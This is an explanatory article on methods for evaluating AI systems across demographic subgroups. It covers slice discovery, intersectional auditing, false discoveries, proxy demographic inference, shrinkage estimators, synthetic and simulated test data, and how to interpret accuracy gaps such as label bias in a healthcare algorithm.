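Slice discovery searches for groups that no one thought of in advance. A slice is a set of test cases with something in common, such as photographs taken in snow. The usual method has four steps:

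1. Convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together.
2. Group nearby cases into clusters, often taking into account which ones the system got wrong.
3. Rank the clusters by error rate.
4. Describe in words what the cases in the worst clusters share.

*Domino* (2022), which introduced one such method, counts a search as successful if it recovers groups that an expert in the subject would recognise.

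The last step is less reliable than it looks. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices of photographs to 15 computer science students, who described where they thought an image model was failing. The researchers tested each description on a new sample of matching images and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below its usual level. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for slices from Domino, 49% for slices from PlaneSpot, a rival method, and 35% for a random selection of the model's errors. Only Domino was significantly better than the random selection.

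Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a slice were no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms search for errors, so they may pick out the failures within a group and leave out the successes. For example, a slice could contain only snowy photographs that the model got wrong, even if the model handles most snowy photographs well. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses, which evaluators should test on all the cases that fit the description. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) involves a person earlier, to confirm whether particular cases belong to a suspected slice.

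Subgroup auditing starts from known attributes and searches their combinations. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, explain the need for it with a system that approves only Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
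| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate breakdowns by race and by sex can show no gap even when there are gaps between groups defined by both. These gaps can arise without anyone intending them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports experiments in which common methods for making a system fair on single attributes often left large gaps between intersectional groups.

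Checking every combination becomes impractical as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 combinations, and into more than 59,000 overlapping groups if the auditor can also ignore some attributes. Kearns and colleagues instead have the auditor train a second model to predict the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If it succeeds, the people for whom it predicts approval form a group that the system treats differently. The researchers prove that no efficient method can be expected to find the worst group in every case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often work well enough.

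Their measure of unfairness for a group $g$ is its share of the population multiplied by its gap from the overall rate:

$$\Pr(g) \times |\Pr(\text{approved}) - \Pr(\text{approved} \mid g)|$$

For Black women in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the auditor allows at most 0.01, a group with 20% of the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 5 points, but a group with 1% can differ by any amount. Discounting small groups keeps the audit from flagging random variation, but it also gives those groups the least protection.

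### The risk of false discoveries

Anyone who searches enough groups will find one with bad results. Kearns and colleagues point out that an auditor could even define a group as everyone the system got wrong, and that group's error rate would be 100%. They avoid this by limiting the search to groups that a simple rule can define. Even with this limit, an auditor who tests 41 properties at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms if none of the properties matters.

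Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called JANUS, which splits the test cases in half. In the first half, it compares the error gap for each property with the gaps that appear when the property's labels are shuffled at random. Any gap that stands out must reappear in the second half, in the same direction and at least 10 points in size.

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 115 questions about long documents and got 51% of them wrong. A slice-search tool found a group of these questions with a 93% error rate, but JANUS, applied to the same answers, confirmed none of the 41 properties it tested. In a related analysis, the only gap that stood out in the first half of the data shrank from 36 points to 5 in the second half.

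The model could still have real weaknesses. In simulations with samples of this size, JANUS confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 4% of the time, and the gap had to be about 46 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. Small samples therefore produce both false alarms and missed problems. A standard statistical correction for multiple tests, combined with the same second-half check, found the same patterns as JANUS and raised fewer false alarms. Auditors can get most of the benefit without a new method by setting aside some of their data.

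### What if the developer doesn't know who the users are?

To break results down by group, evaluators need to know which group each user belongs to, and often they don't. A participant in the study by Madaio and colleagues said their team had no approved way to collect the personal information a fairness test would need, because the company's privacy rules restricted it.

Asking users is the most direct solution, and it lets them describe themselves. But many will decline, and those who answer may not be representative. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have given their race or ethnicity. When the company tried to correct for who had answered, it could recover the direction of a gap but not its size.

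LinkedIn now combines these answers with estimates from surnames and postcodes. For a person with surname $s$ who lives in area $g$, the probability of belonging to group $r$ is

$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')}$$

As a simplified example with only two groups, suppose that 60% of people with a member's surname are Black and 40% are white, and that a Black American is twice as likely as a white American to live in the member's area. The odds are then 0.6 × 2 to 0.4 × 1, so the probability that the member is Black is 75%. LinkedIn gives the member's result a weight of 0.75 in the average for Black members and 0.25 in the average for white members, and never uses the probability to label the member as one or the other.

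Splitting people between groups by estimated probability can hide much of a gap. Suppose a system succeeds for 90% of one group and 70% of another. Half of the users have a 75% chance of belonging to the first group, and the other half have a 25% chance. If success depends only on the group, it will be 85% in the first half and 75% in the second. The weighted averages are 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 75 = 82.5% for the first group and 77.5% for the second, so a 20-point gap looks like 5 points. When success also depends on where people live, the error can take other forms. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates can bias the results, and say that they still need to calibrate the method for LinkedIn's members. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that inferred race is "not a neutral substitute" for the real information, especially when regulators rely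 on it.

Inference also raises ethical objections. Barocas and colleagues argue that treating a visible trait as a sign of race or gender can stereotype people and impose an identity on them. Using probabilities softens this objection, but people still haven't agreed to the guess. The guesses could also leak or be used for purposes unrelated to fairness. To limit these risks, one team at LinkedIn holds the probabilities and another holds the system's results. They combine the two in encrypted form, decrypt only the totals for each group, and then delete the individual data. A trusted third party could do a similar job for companies that can't build such a system. Neither arrangement helps much for a chatbot with anonymous users, because its developer may have no surnames or addresses from which to infer traits.

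Evaluators who recruit a panel can ask people about themselves instead of guessing, get their consent, pay them and make sure that each group is large enough. But recruiting a panel costs more, and it puts the burden of testing on the people whom systems already serve badly. Recruitment can also exclude people. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which many disabled participants couldn't record and upload the samples that researchers wanted. Several teams in the study by Madaio and colleagues considered using their own companies' employees as a cheaper panel, but one participant objected that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us".

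Unlike an analysis of existing users, a panel can include people who have never used the system. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people without access may never enter the data. For example, comparing error rates among people who applied to a benefits service won't reveal whether some groups gave up because applying was too hard.

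## How can results for small groups be estimated reliably?

Each extra attribute used to define groups leaves fewer people in each group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes, including 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Race, age and gender divided the patients into 32 groups, and 8 of these had fewer than ten members. Evaluators often leave out such groups or merge them into "other".

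The standard error measures how much a rate would vary from one sample to the next:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the rate and $n$ is the number of cases. With an error rate of 20% and 25 cases, the standard error is 8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends about two standard errors each way, from about 4% to 36%.

This shortcut fails in very small groups. If a system is right about all six Hispanic women over 80, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that six patients are enough to prove it never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval gives a more sensible range of 61% to 100% for its accuracy. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) includes this interval in its toolbox for testing medical-imaging models.

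Some metrics use only part of a group's data. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will die. One group had at least 100 patients but only five deaths, so a single patient could change the model's sensitivity (the share of deaths it caught) by 20 percentage points.

### How many people does a comparison need?

Comparing two groups takes more data, because both results are noisy. Suppose a system succeeds for 90% of one group and 85% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

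$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. A gap of 20 points, between 90% and 70%, would need only about 60 people per group. But if 6 in 5,000 patients are Hispanic women over 80, a random sample would need about 570,000 patients to include 680 of them.

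### False alarms and exaggerated gaps

If a system works equally well for all 32 groups and an evaluator runs an independent test on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. The Holm-Bonferroni correction brings this down to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/32, the second with 0.05/31 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The correction also lowers the power of the tests. At the first threshold, detecting the gap between 90% and 85% would take about 1,400 people per group instead of 680.

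Running fewer tests also helps. Sutariya and Petersen compare each group only with people who differ from it on every attribute, which takes 32 tests rather than the 496 needed to compare every pair. The evaluator has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because looking at all 32 and testing only the worst is in effect running 32 tests.

Noise also exaggerates gaps between groups. Chance tends to lower the worst group's result and raise the best group's, so the measured gap tends to be larger than any true gap. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time for everyone, and an evaluator tests it on 5,000 people. If they fall into 15 equal age groups, the best and worst groups will differ by about 8 points on average. If they fall into 40 equal language groups, the difference will be about 15 points. The evaluator might conclude that language affects accuracy more than age does, even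 though neither has any effect.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six measures of disparity they examined. For the variance between groups, they could calculate it exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $\sigma_k$ is the standard error for group $k$. An evaluator can therefore subtract the average squared standard error. Confidence intervals often need a second correction. A common way to calculate them, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the observed data, which adds the same kind of noise again.

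In one simulation, Lum and colleagues gave 100 groups of 50 people the same true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. The uncorrected 95% intervals never included zero, and neither did the intervals with only the first correction. With both corrections, 99.7% of the intervals included zero. On real census data, the uncorrected intervals suggested that a model's true positive rate varied by age and race, but the corrected intervals could not rule out that it was the same across groups.

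The formula corrects the variance but not the gap between the best and worst groups. To assess that gap, an evaluator can simulate how large it would be if all groups had the same true result, then compare the observed gap with the simulated one.

### Testing more people from small groups

The most direct remedy is to oversample small groups, meaning to test more of their members than their share of users would call for. Suppose a system succeeds for 90% of a large group and 70% of a small one that makes up 5% of users, and the evaluator can afford 1,000 tests:

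| | Proportional sample | Equal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the large and small groups | 950 and 50 | 500 and 500 |
| Standard error, small group | 6.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Standard error, all users | 1.0 point | 1.3 points |

The equal sample makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise, but its unweighted average would be 80%, while the system succeeds for 89% of users. The evaluator has to weight each group's result by its real share of users, which gives 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 89%. HUMAINE uses census weights for the same purpose.

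Oversampling a small group works only if enough people or records from that group exist. Sutariya and Petersen wanted their test set of chest X-rays to include 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups, but the database had fewer for some combinations of label and group.

### Shrinkage

When more data are out of reach, an evaluator can still improve on the raw results. Suppose a system succeeds in 17 of 25 tests for one group, or 68%, and its overall success rate is 85%. Some of the 17-point difference is probably bad luck. Shrinkage allows for this by moving each group's result part of the way towards the overall rate:

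$$\hat{\mu}_g = \bar{\mu} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}(Z_g - \bar{\mu})$$

Here $Z_g$ is the group's raw result, $\bar{\mu}$ is the overall rate, $\sigma_g$ is the group's standard error and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the groups' true results. If $\tau$ is 5 points and the standard error, calculated from the overall rate, is 7.1, then the fraction is 25 / (25 + 51) = 0.33. The estimate is 85 − 0.33 × 17 = 79.4%. With more cases, the same raw result of 68% moves less:

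| Cases | Standard error | Weight on the group's own result | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.1 points | 33% | 79.4% |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 66% | 73.7% |
| 400 | 1.8 points | 89% | 69.9% |

The raw result is right on average but varies a lot. Shrinking it towards the overall rate introduces bias but makes it vary much less. If the true results have a standard deviation of 5 points across groups, shrinking cuts the typical error for a group of 25 from 7.1 points to 4.1.

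This version is called empirical Bayes because the evaluator estimates $\tau$ from the data. An older version, the James-Stein estimator, moves every group's result by the same fraction. Willard James and Charles Stein proved that when there are at least three groups and the results are normally distributed with equal noise, this estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw results, whatever the true values are. The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate for a particular group can be worse than its raw result.

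### Borrowing from groups that share an attribute

A hierarchical model estimates the result for Hispanic women over 80 using what the data show about other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80, whereas shrinking the result towards the average patient makes no special use of this information. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) models a group's result as the sum of an overall level, an effect for each attribute and an effect for the particular combination, and estimates from the data how large each kind of effect tends to be. If results vary a lot with age and hardly at all with sex, the estimate for older women will stay close to the one for older people in general.

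The method can also combine data from several organisations that use the same AI model. Each organisation needs to share only its group averages, the number of cases in each group and an estimate of the noise, not individual records. A test with census data treated 50 US states and territories as separate organisations. Combining their data roughly halved the error for a typical state and made the estimates worse for only two. On a speech-recognition task, raw averages had 2 to 3.5 times as much error as the method's estimates. Data from even one other organisation helped, so two hospitals that bought the same system could benefit from combining their results.

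Evaluators often follow a hierarchical model with post-stratification, which again weights each group by its share of the population, but uses the modelled estimates instead of the raw ones. Bad results that six patients had by chance then distort the total less. Post-stratification improves estimates for the whole population or for broad groups, such as all women. It doesn't further improve the estimate for the six patients' own group, and it can't correct for volunteers who differ from others in their group.

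Herlihy and colleagues take a similar approach with structured regression. They predict each group's result from indicators for race, age and gender, an indicator for each of the 32 combinations, and facts about the patients such as how often they had been in hospital. They then choose the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_g \frac{1}{\sigma_g^2}\left(\hat{\mu}_g - Z_g\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

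The first part penalises estimates that are far from the raw results, especially where the raw results are precise. The second part, regularization, penalises large coefficients $\theta_j$, so an indicator affects the estimates only if it improves the fit enough. If $\lambda$ is zero, the estimates equal the raw results, and if it is very large, every group gets the same estimate. The researchers chose the $\lambda$ whose estimates best predicted data held back from the fit.

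Researchers tested structured regression by treating 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, repeatedly drawing test sets of 5,000, and comparing the estimates with the true values. The AI system predicted which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Structured regression was considerably more accurate than the raw results, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. James-Stein and empirical Bayes were nearly as accurate, so most of the improvement seems to come from shrinkage of some kind.

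The confidence intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to collecting about 56% more data. For a sample with six Hispanic women over 80, that would be like having nine, which is still very few.

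### Could pooling hide a group that really is different?

Shrinkage could hide a real disparity, and is most likely to do so where data are scarcest. If the true success rate for the group of 25 in the earlier example is 68%, the shrunk estimate would be about 79% on average, with a typical error of 12 points, compared with 9 for the raw result. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased towards finding less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is.

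These models do include interaction terms, which let a group differ from what its separate attributes predict. In structured regression, the indicator for Hispanic women over 80 can move their estimate away from those for women, Hispanic patients and older people. But with six patients, the evidence will rarely be strong enough to outweigh the penalty. Interactions are also hard to detect in general. If people are spread evenly over four groups defined by two attributes, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an equally large gap between two halves of the sample.

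The other reply is to check whether the simpler model fits, using a goodness-of-fit test. The evaluator fits one model with only the separate attributes and another that adds their interactions, then checks whether the second improves the fit by more than chance would explain. Herlihy and colleagues tried this on four datasets they had designed. The test detected the interaction in the only dataset that had one, and found none in two of the others. In the fourth, where results depended only on patients' number of diagnoses, it indicated an interaction between age and race that the researchers hadn't built in.

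Their speech-recognition example shows how easily such a test can mislead. The 4,282 recordings seemed to show that race and gender interacted, but they came from only 105 speakers, and several recordings of one person provide less information than the same number from different people. When the researchers averaged each speaker's recordings first, race and gender still mattered separately, but the evidence for an interaction disappeared, although there may still have been one. Similarly, they found no significant differences between groups in how often the hospital model missed patients who later returned, but the intervals were so wide that large differences could have gone unnoticed.

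The objection therefore still holds for the smallest groups. An evaluator should publish the raw result and the number of cases next to the shrunk estimate. The shrunk estimate is usually better, but a very bad raw result is a good reason to test more people from that group before attributing the result to chance.

### Synthetic test cases

When real cases are scarce, a generative model can produce artificial ones. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on the available test data and used it to generate extra records for small groups. This cut the average error for intersectional groups to 11.9, from 20.3 with the real test data alone. When the method works, it does so by applying patterns from the rest of the data, not by adding new facts about the small group, so it raises the same worry as shrinkage. The researchers scored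 only intersections with at least 100 cases and warned that the method could fail for groups with only a handful.

More recent evidence comes from Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, who generated chest scans for patients of a given sex, age and Covid status. They used these scans to test models that diagnose Covid, then compared the results with those from a large set of real scans. The table gives the average error in estimating a model's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect diagnosis:

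| Real images available for the group | Small real test set | Synthetic test set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

Synthetic scans worked better than real ones when real scans were scarce, but worse when there were plenty. The comparison favors the synthetic scans, though, because the generator had trained on most of the images in the large reference set, far more data than the small test set contained. A hospital with only the small set couldn't have built the generator. The images are also slices of scans, about 90 per patient, so 1,500 of them represent only about 17 people. When a separate model estimated patients' ages from the synthetic scans, it picked the intended age group, out of five, only 37% of the time, so some scans meant to represent women over 80 may not have resembled scans of people that old.

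A large synthetic sample can also create false confidence. Generating a million cases makes the ordinary standard error tiny but does not correct the generator's mistakes. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) cites research in which treating synthetic data as real produced biased results and badly wrong confidence intervals.

It is safer to use real data to correct the synthetic estimate. An evaluator can measure the difference between synthetic and real results on a small matched sample, then adjust the estimate from the large synthetic sample by that difference. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) describes an earlier procedure that combines a little human data with a lot of synthetic data. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends using scarce human data for this kind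 of correction rather than for training the generator. The correction must still be estimated from real people in the group, so it will be very noisy if there are only six of them.

### Simulated users

Developers often test conversational systems by having a language model play the user. In customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench, the simulated customer might ask to return an order, and the AI agent has to make the right changes in a database.

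*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people on 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to make the agent's job easier by being polite, giving all the details at once and rarely complaining. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic customers. Telling one simulator about these differences made it more realistic in some ways but less realistic overall.

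The error in simulated results differs between groups, which makes comparisons between groups less reliable. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent had succeeded half the time with simulated users. With real Americans, it succeeded 50.6% of the time for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. On average, the simulation was about right for the first group but overestimated success by about 11 points for the second. The errors were larger when the researchers compared simulated and real success rates at each level of difficulty, averaging 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

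Some of that error is probably another case of selecting on noise, because the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs of each. A task that failed all five times was likely to go better the next time. But both groups did the same tasks, so this is unlikely to explain why one group's error was so much larger. The agent was GPT-4o, and its success rates are out of date. The problem with the simulators may last longer, because language models have less training data about some people, including older people, those on low incomes and speakers of less common languages. These are often the groups for which evaluators most need extra data.

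Simulators are still good for cheap, repeatable comparisons. Zhou and colleagues suggest using them to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. To learn about small groups, an evaluator would have to oversample them in that second step. Seshadri and colleagues aimed for about 40 people in each group but could recruit only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over.

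## Does a gap between groups show that the system serves one of them badly?

With enough data, an evaluator can be confident that a gap between two groups isn't due to chance, but its cause may still be unclear. If a hospital's risk model is less accurate for older patients, the accuracy figures alone won't show whether its developers had too little data about them or whether older patients' health is harder to predict.

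*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will develop a disease. The best possible predictor gives each person's true probability of the outcome, given the information available to it. The paper's main result is that even this predictor usually performs differently across groups whose cases differ.

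Suppose a disease develops in 10% of patients with normal blood pressure and 40% of those with high blood pressure, and a system predicts the disease from blood pressure alone. Its most accurate prediction for every patient is "no", which is right for 90% of those with normal blood pressure and 60% of those with high blood pressure. If nobody in one group has high blood pressure and half of the other group does, the system is right for 90% of the first group and 75% of the second. No system with the same information could be more accurate for either group.

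Now suppose an audit finds 75% accuracy for both groups. The first group is still getting a system 15 points less accurate than it could be, so equal performance doesn't prove that a system is fair.

### Four ways in which the data can differ

What an evaluator should expect depends on how the groups differ:

- Under covariate shift, the groups contain different mixes of patients but similar patients face the same risk, as when one group is older but a 70-year-old is equally likely to break a hip in either.
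- Under outcome shift, patients with identical records face different risks, as when one group has more asthma attacks because of air pollution that nobody recorded.
- Under label shift, a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it, as when pneumonia is more common in one group but shows up on X-rays in the same way.
- Under selection bias, the data leave people out in a way that distorts the results, as when patients who can't afford a clinic never enter its records.

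A comparison is stable if the best possible predictor would get the same result for both groups. The overall average isn't stable under any of these differences. Pfohl and colleagues work out which narrower comparisons are:

| Difference | Compare patients who have the same | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Recorded features | The system ignores group membership, or makes the best possible use of it |
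| Outcome shift | Risk score | The system uses group membership and predicts as well as possible for each group |
| Label shift | True outcome | The system ignores group membership |
| Selection bias | Depends on why people are missing | |

Many audits compare sensitivity, the share of sick patients that a system detects. Because this compares patients with the same true outcome, a faultless system can be expected to score equally across groups only under label shift, when the groups differ in how common the disease is but not in how it looks. Real groups often differ in several ways at once. A disease can also look different in each group, which *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) calls presentation shift. The paper gives the example of regions that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease.

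### Comparing like with like

Suppose a system gives correct answers in 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, whichever group the patient belongs to:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of easy cases | 80% | 40% |
| Share of hard cases | 20% | 60% |
| Raw accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| Accuracy with 60% easy and 40% hard cases | 78% | 78% |

The raw gap is 12 points, and it disappears once both groups have the same mix. To get the last row, an evaluator gives each case a weight, for which *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (2026) sets out the formula:

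$$w_g(v) = \frac{P_{\text{common}}(v)}{P_g(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the type of case, $P_g(v)$ is its share of group $g$'s cases, and $P_{\text{common}}(v)$ is its share of the common mix. A hard case in group 1 gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and an easy one gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

Reweighting can also reveal a gap. Suppose a third group has the same easy mix as group 1, and the system is right in 80% of its easy cases and 40% of its hard ones. The system's raw accuracy for this group is 72%, the same as for group 2, but with the common mix it would be 64%, 14 points lower than for group 2. As in Simpson's paradox, the difference in the mix of cases masked the difference in accuracy.

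Weights can become extreme. If hard cases made up 1% of a group and 30% of the common mix, each would count 30 times, and a few patients would decide the result. Pfohl and colleagues avoid this by reweighting the whole population to match one group's mix, then comparing the result with that group's own:

$$T_a = \text{result for group } a - \text{result for the population, reweighted to } a\text{'s mix}$$

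In the example, the population would score 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72% with group 2's mix, so $T$ is zero. Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with their features belongs to the group, and a probability can't exceed 1. One drawback is that the population includes the group itself, which makes a given gap look smaller when the group is large.

Reweighting cannot help with cases that occur in only one group. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a drop in performance into three parts: more cases of a familiar but difficult kind, a changed relationship between features and outcomes, and cases that were rare or absent before. Reweighting accounts only for the first part.

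Studies of chest X-ray models show both possible results of adjusting a comparison between groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) defined bias as a difference in performance between groups, and reported that models wrongly cleared patients from underserved groups more often. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on two public datasets. In one, the model wrongly cleared 23% of abnormal scans from Black patients and 20% of those from white patients. In the other, the figures were 25% and 19%.

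Black patients in these datasets were younger on average and had different rates of disease. When the researchers resampled the test scans to balance race, age and disease rates, the gap disappeared in the first dataset and shrank to one point in the second. But a gap remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In the first dataset, the model detected it in 71% of affected scans from Black patients and 77% of those from white patients. After resampling, the figures were 72% and 78%. The model also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients, so part of this gap may come from using the same cut-off for everyone.

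### Does the adjustment explain the gap away?

In the made-up example, the system treats similar cases alike, but people in group 2 get a wrong answer 28% of the time, compared with 16% for group 1. Whether this is a disparity depends on which differences between the groups an evaluator is willing to discount.

*Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019) makes that value judgement explicit. It calls a variable "allowable" if the differences it produces are fair, and adjusts only for allowable variables when defining the disparity. For instance, the US Institute of Medicine counts a difference in healthcare as a disparity if it isn't due to patients' health needs or preferences. Under that definition, an evaluator can adjust for how ill patients are but not for their income.

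Jackson's main example is how well a health system controls high blood pressure in Black and white patients. Black patients are typically younger, and high blood pressure is easier to control in younger people, so failing to adjust for age would hide some unfairness. Whether to adjust for chronic conditions such as diabetes is less clear. Barriers to care leave Black patients with more of these conditions by the time they reach a clinic. The clinic can't change that history, but it can adapt their treatment. Jackson thinks one could reasonably refuse to adjust for such conditions, because a clinic's failure to respond to them is part of the disparity. But if an outside body is ranking clinics, leaving out the adjustment could encourage them to avoid complicated patients.

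An AI system's hard cases may be hard because nobody could predict them better with the available information, or because the developer collected too few examples. Pfohl and colleagues warn that adjustment can't distinguish these explanations, because a poor model that ignores group membership can pass the same test as the best possible one. Suppose better training data would raise accuracy on hard cases from 60% to 85%. Group 1's overall accuracy would rise from 84% to 89% and group 2's from 72% to 87%. A developer who dismissed the raw gap as "explained" would miss this chance to cut it from 12 points to 2.

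A raw gap in accuracy also doesn't show which group benefits more from the system. If people without the system would be right in 80% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, the system raises accuracy by 14 percentage points in group 1 and 22 in group 2, even though it is less accurate for group 2.

### When a harmful system looks equal

Every comparison so far assumes that the recorded answers, or labels, are correct. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between the label and what it is supposed to represent, where the mismatch differs between groups.

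In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) explain how such labels can reverse an audit's result. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease. Doctors diagnosed all 200 in one group but only 150 in the other, and the evaluator uses their diagnoses as the correct answers. A model that copies the doctors scores 100% in both groups, although it misses 50 sick people in the second. A model that finds every sick person also scores 100% in the first group, but in the second the evaluator counts 50 of its correct diagnoses as false alarms, so the audit would favour the harmful model. Reweighting can't correct this, and the most reliable remedy is to have experts label the cases again.

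Models don't always learn the bias in their labels. In 11 comparisons using medical images, Jones and Glocker changed a quarter of one group's positive labels to negative, trained models on the altered labels, and tested them on correct ones. They found no significant loss of accuracy where a patient's group was hard to recognise from the image, but the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy where it was easy. A model that can identify the group can learn a separate, wrong rule for it.

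The best-known case of label bias comes from US healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients for a programme offering extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' future costs. It did not use race as an input.

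The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the risk score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. A check of costs alone would have found little wrong, because at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year on average and white patients $4,995. But with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, partly because they had more difficulty getting care, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were.

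Comparing patients with the same risk score is the comparison that stays stable under outcome shift, but here it was falsely reassuring because the label was wrong. The number of diagnosed conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since patients must see a doctor to be diagnosed. But blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

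In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to change the label the system predicted to a combination of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. This reduced how much sicker Black patients were than white patients with the same score by 84%.

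Records that leave people out can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose a system works for 90% of the patients in each group's records, but the records cover only 60% of the second group, and the system would work for half of the people left out. Its true success rate in that group is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

One simulation by Pfohl and colleagues combines unequal outcomes with data that leave some people out. If the outcome is an illness, sick people have a 50% chance of entering the data in one group and 25% in the other, while healthy people in both have an 80% chance. Among people whose true risk is 50%, the risk in the data would be about 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. The best model trained on these data would underestimate the risk in both groups, especially the second, yet it would look accurate when tested on data collected in the same way. If inclusion had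 depended only on features and group membership, the best model with access to both would still have estimated the risks correctly.

### Tests on simulated and census data

To check the theory, Pfohl and colleagues generated 70,000 cases for each kind of difference, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. For models that ignored group membership, matching on features removed the gap in prediction error only under covariate shift, or when the features almost completely revealed the group. Matching on the true outcome removed it only under label shift. These results agree with the theory, but the researchers had designed the data to fit its categories.

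They also used California census survey data, divided by race and ethnicity. The tasks were to predict which of about 950,000 people earned more than $50,000 a year and which of about 729,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. Nobody knows the true causal structure of these data, so the researchers could only test which explanations fitted.

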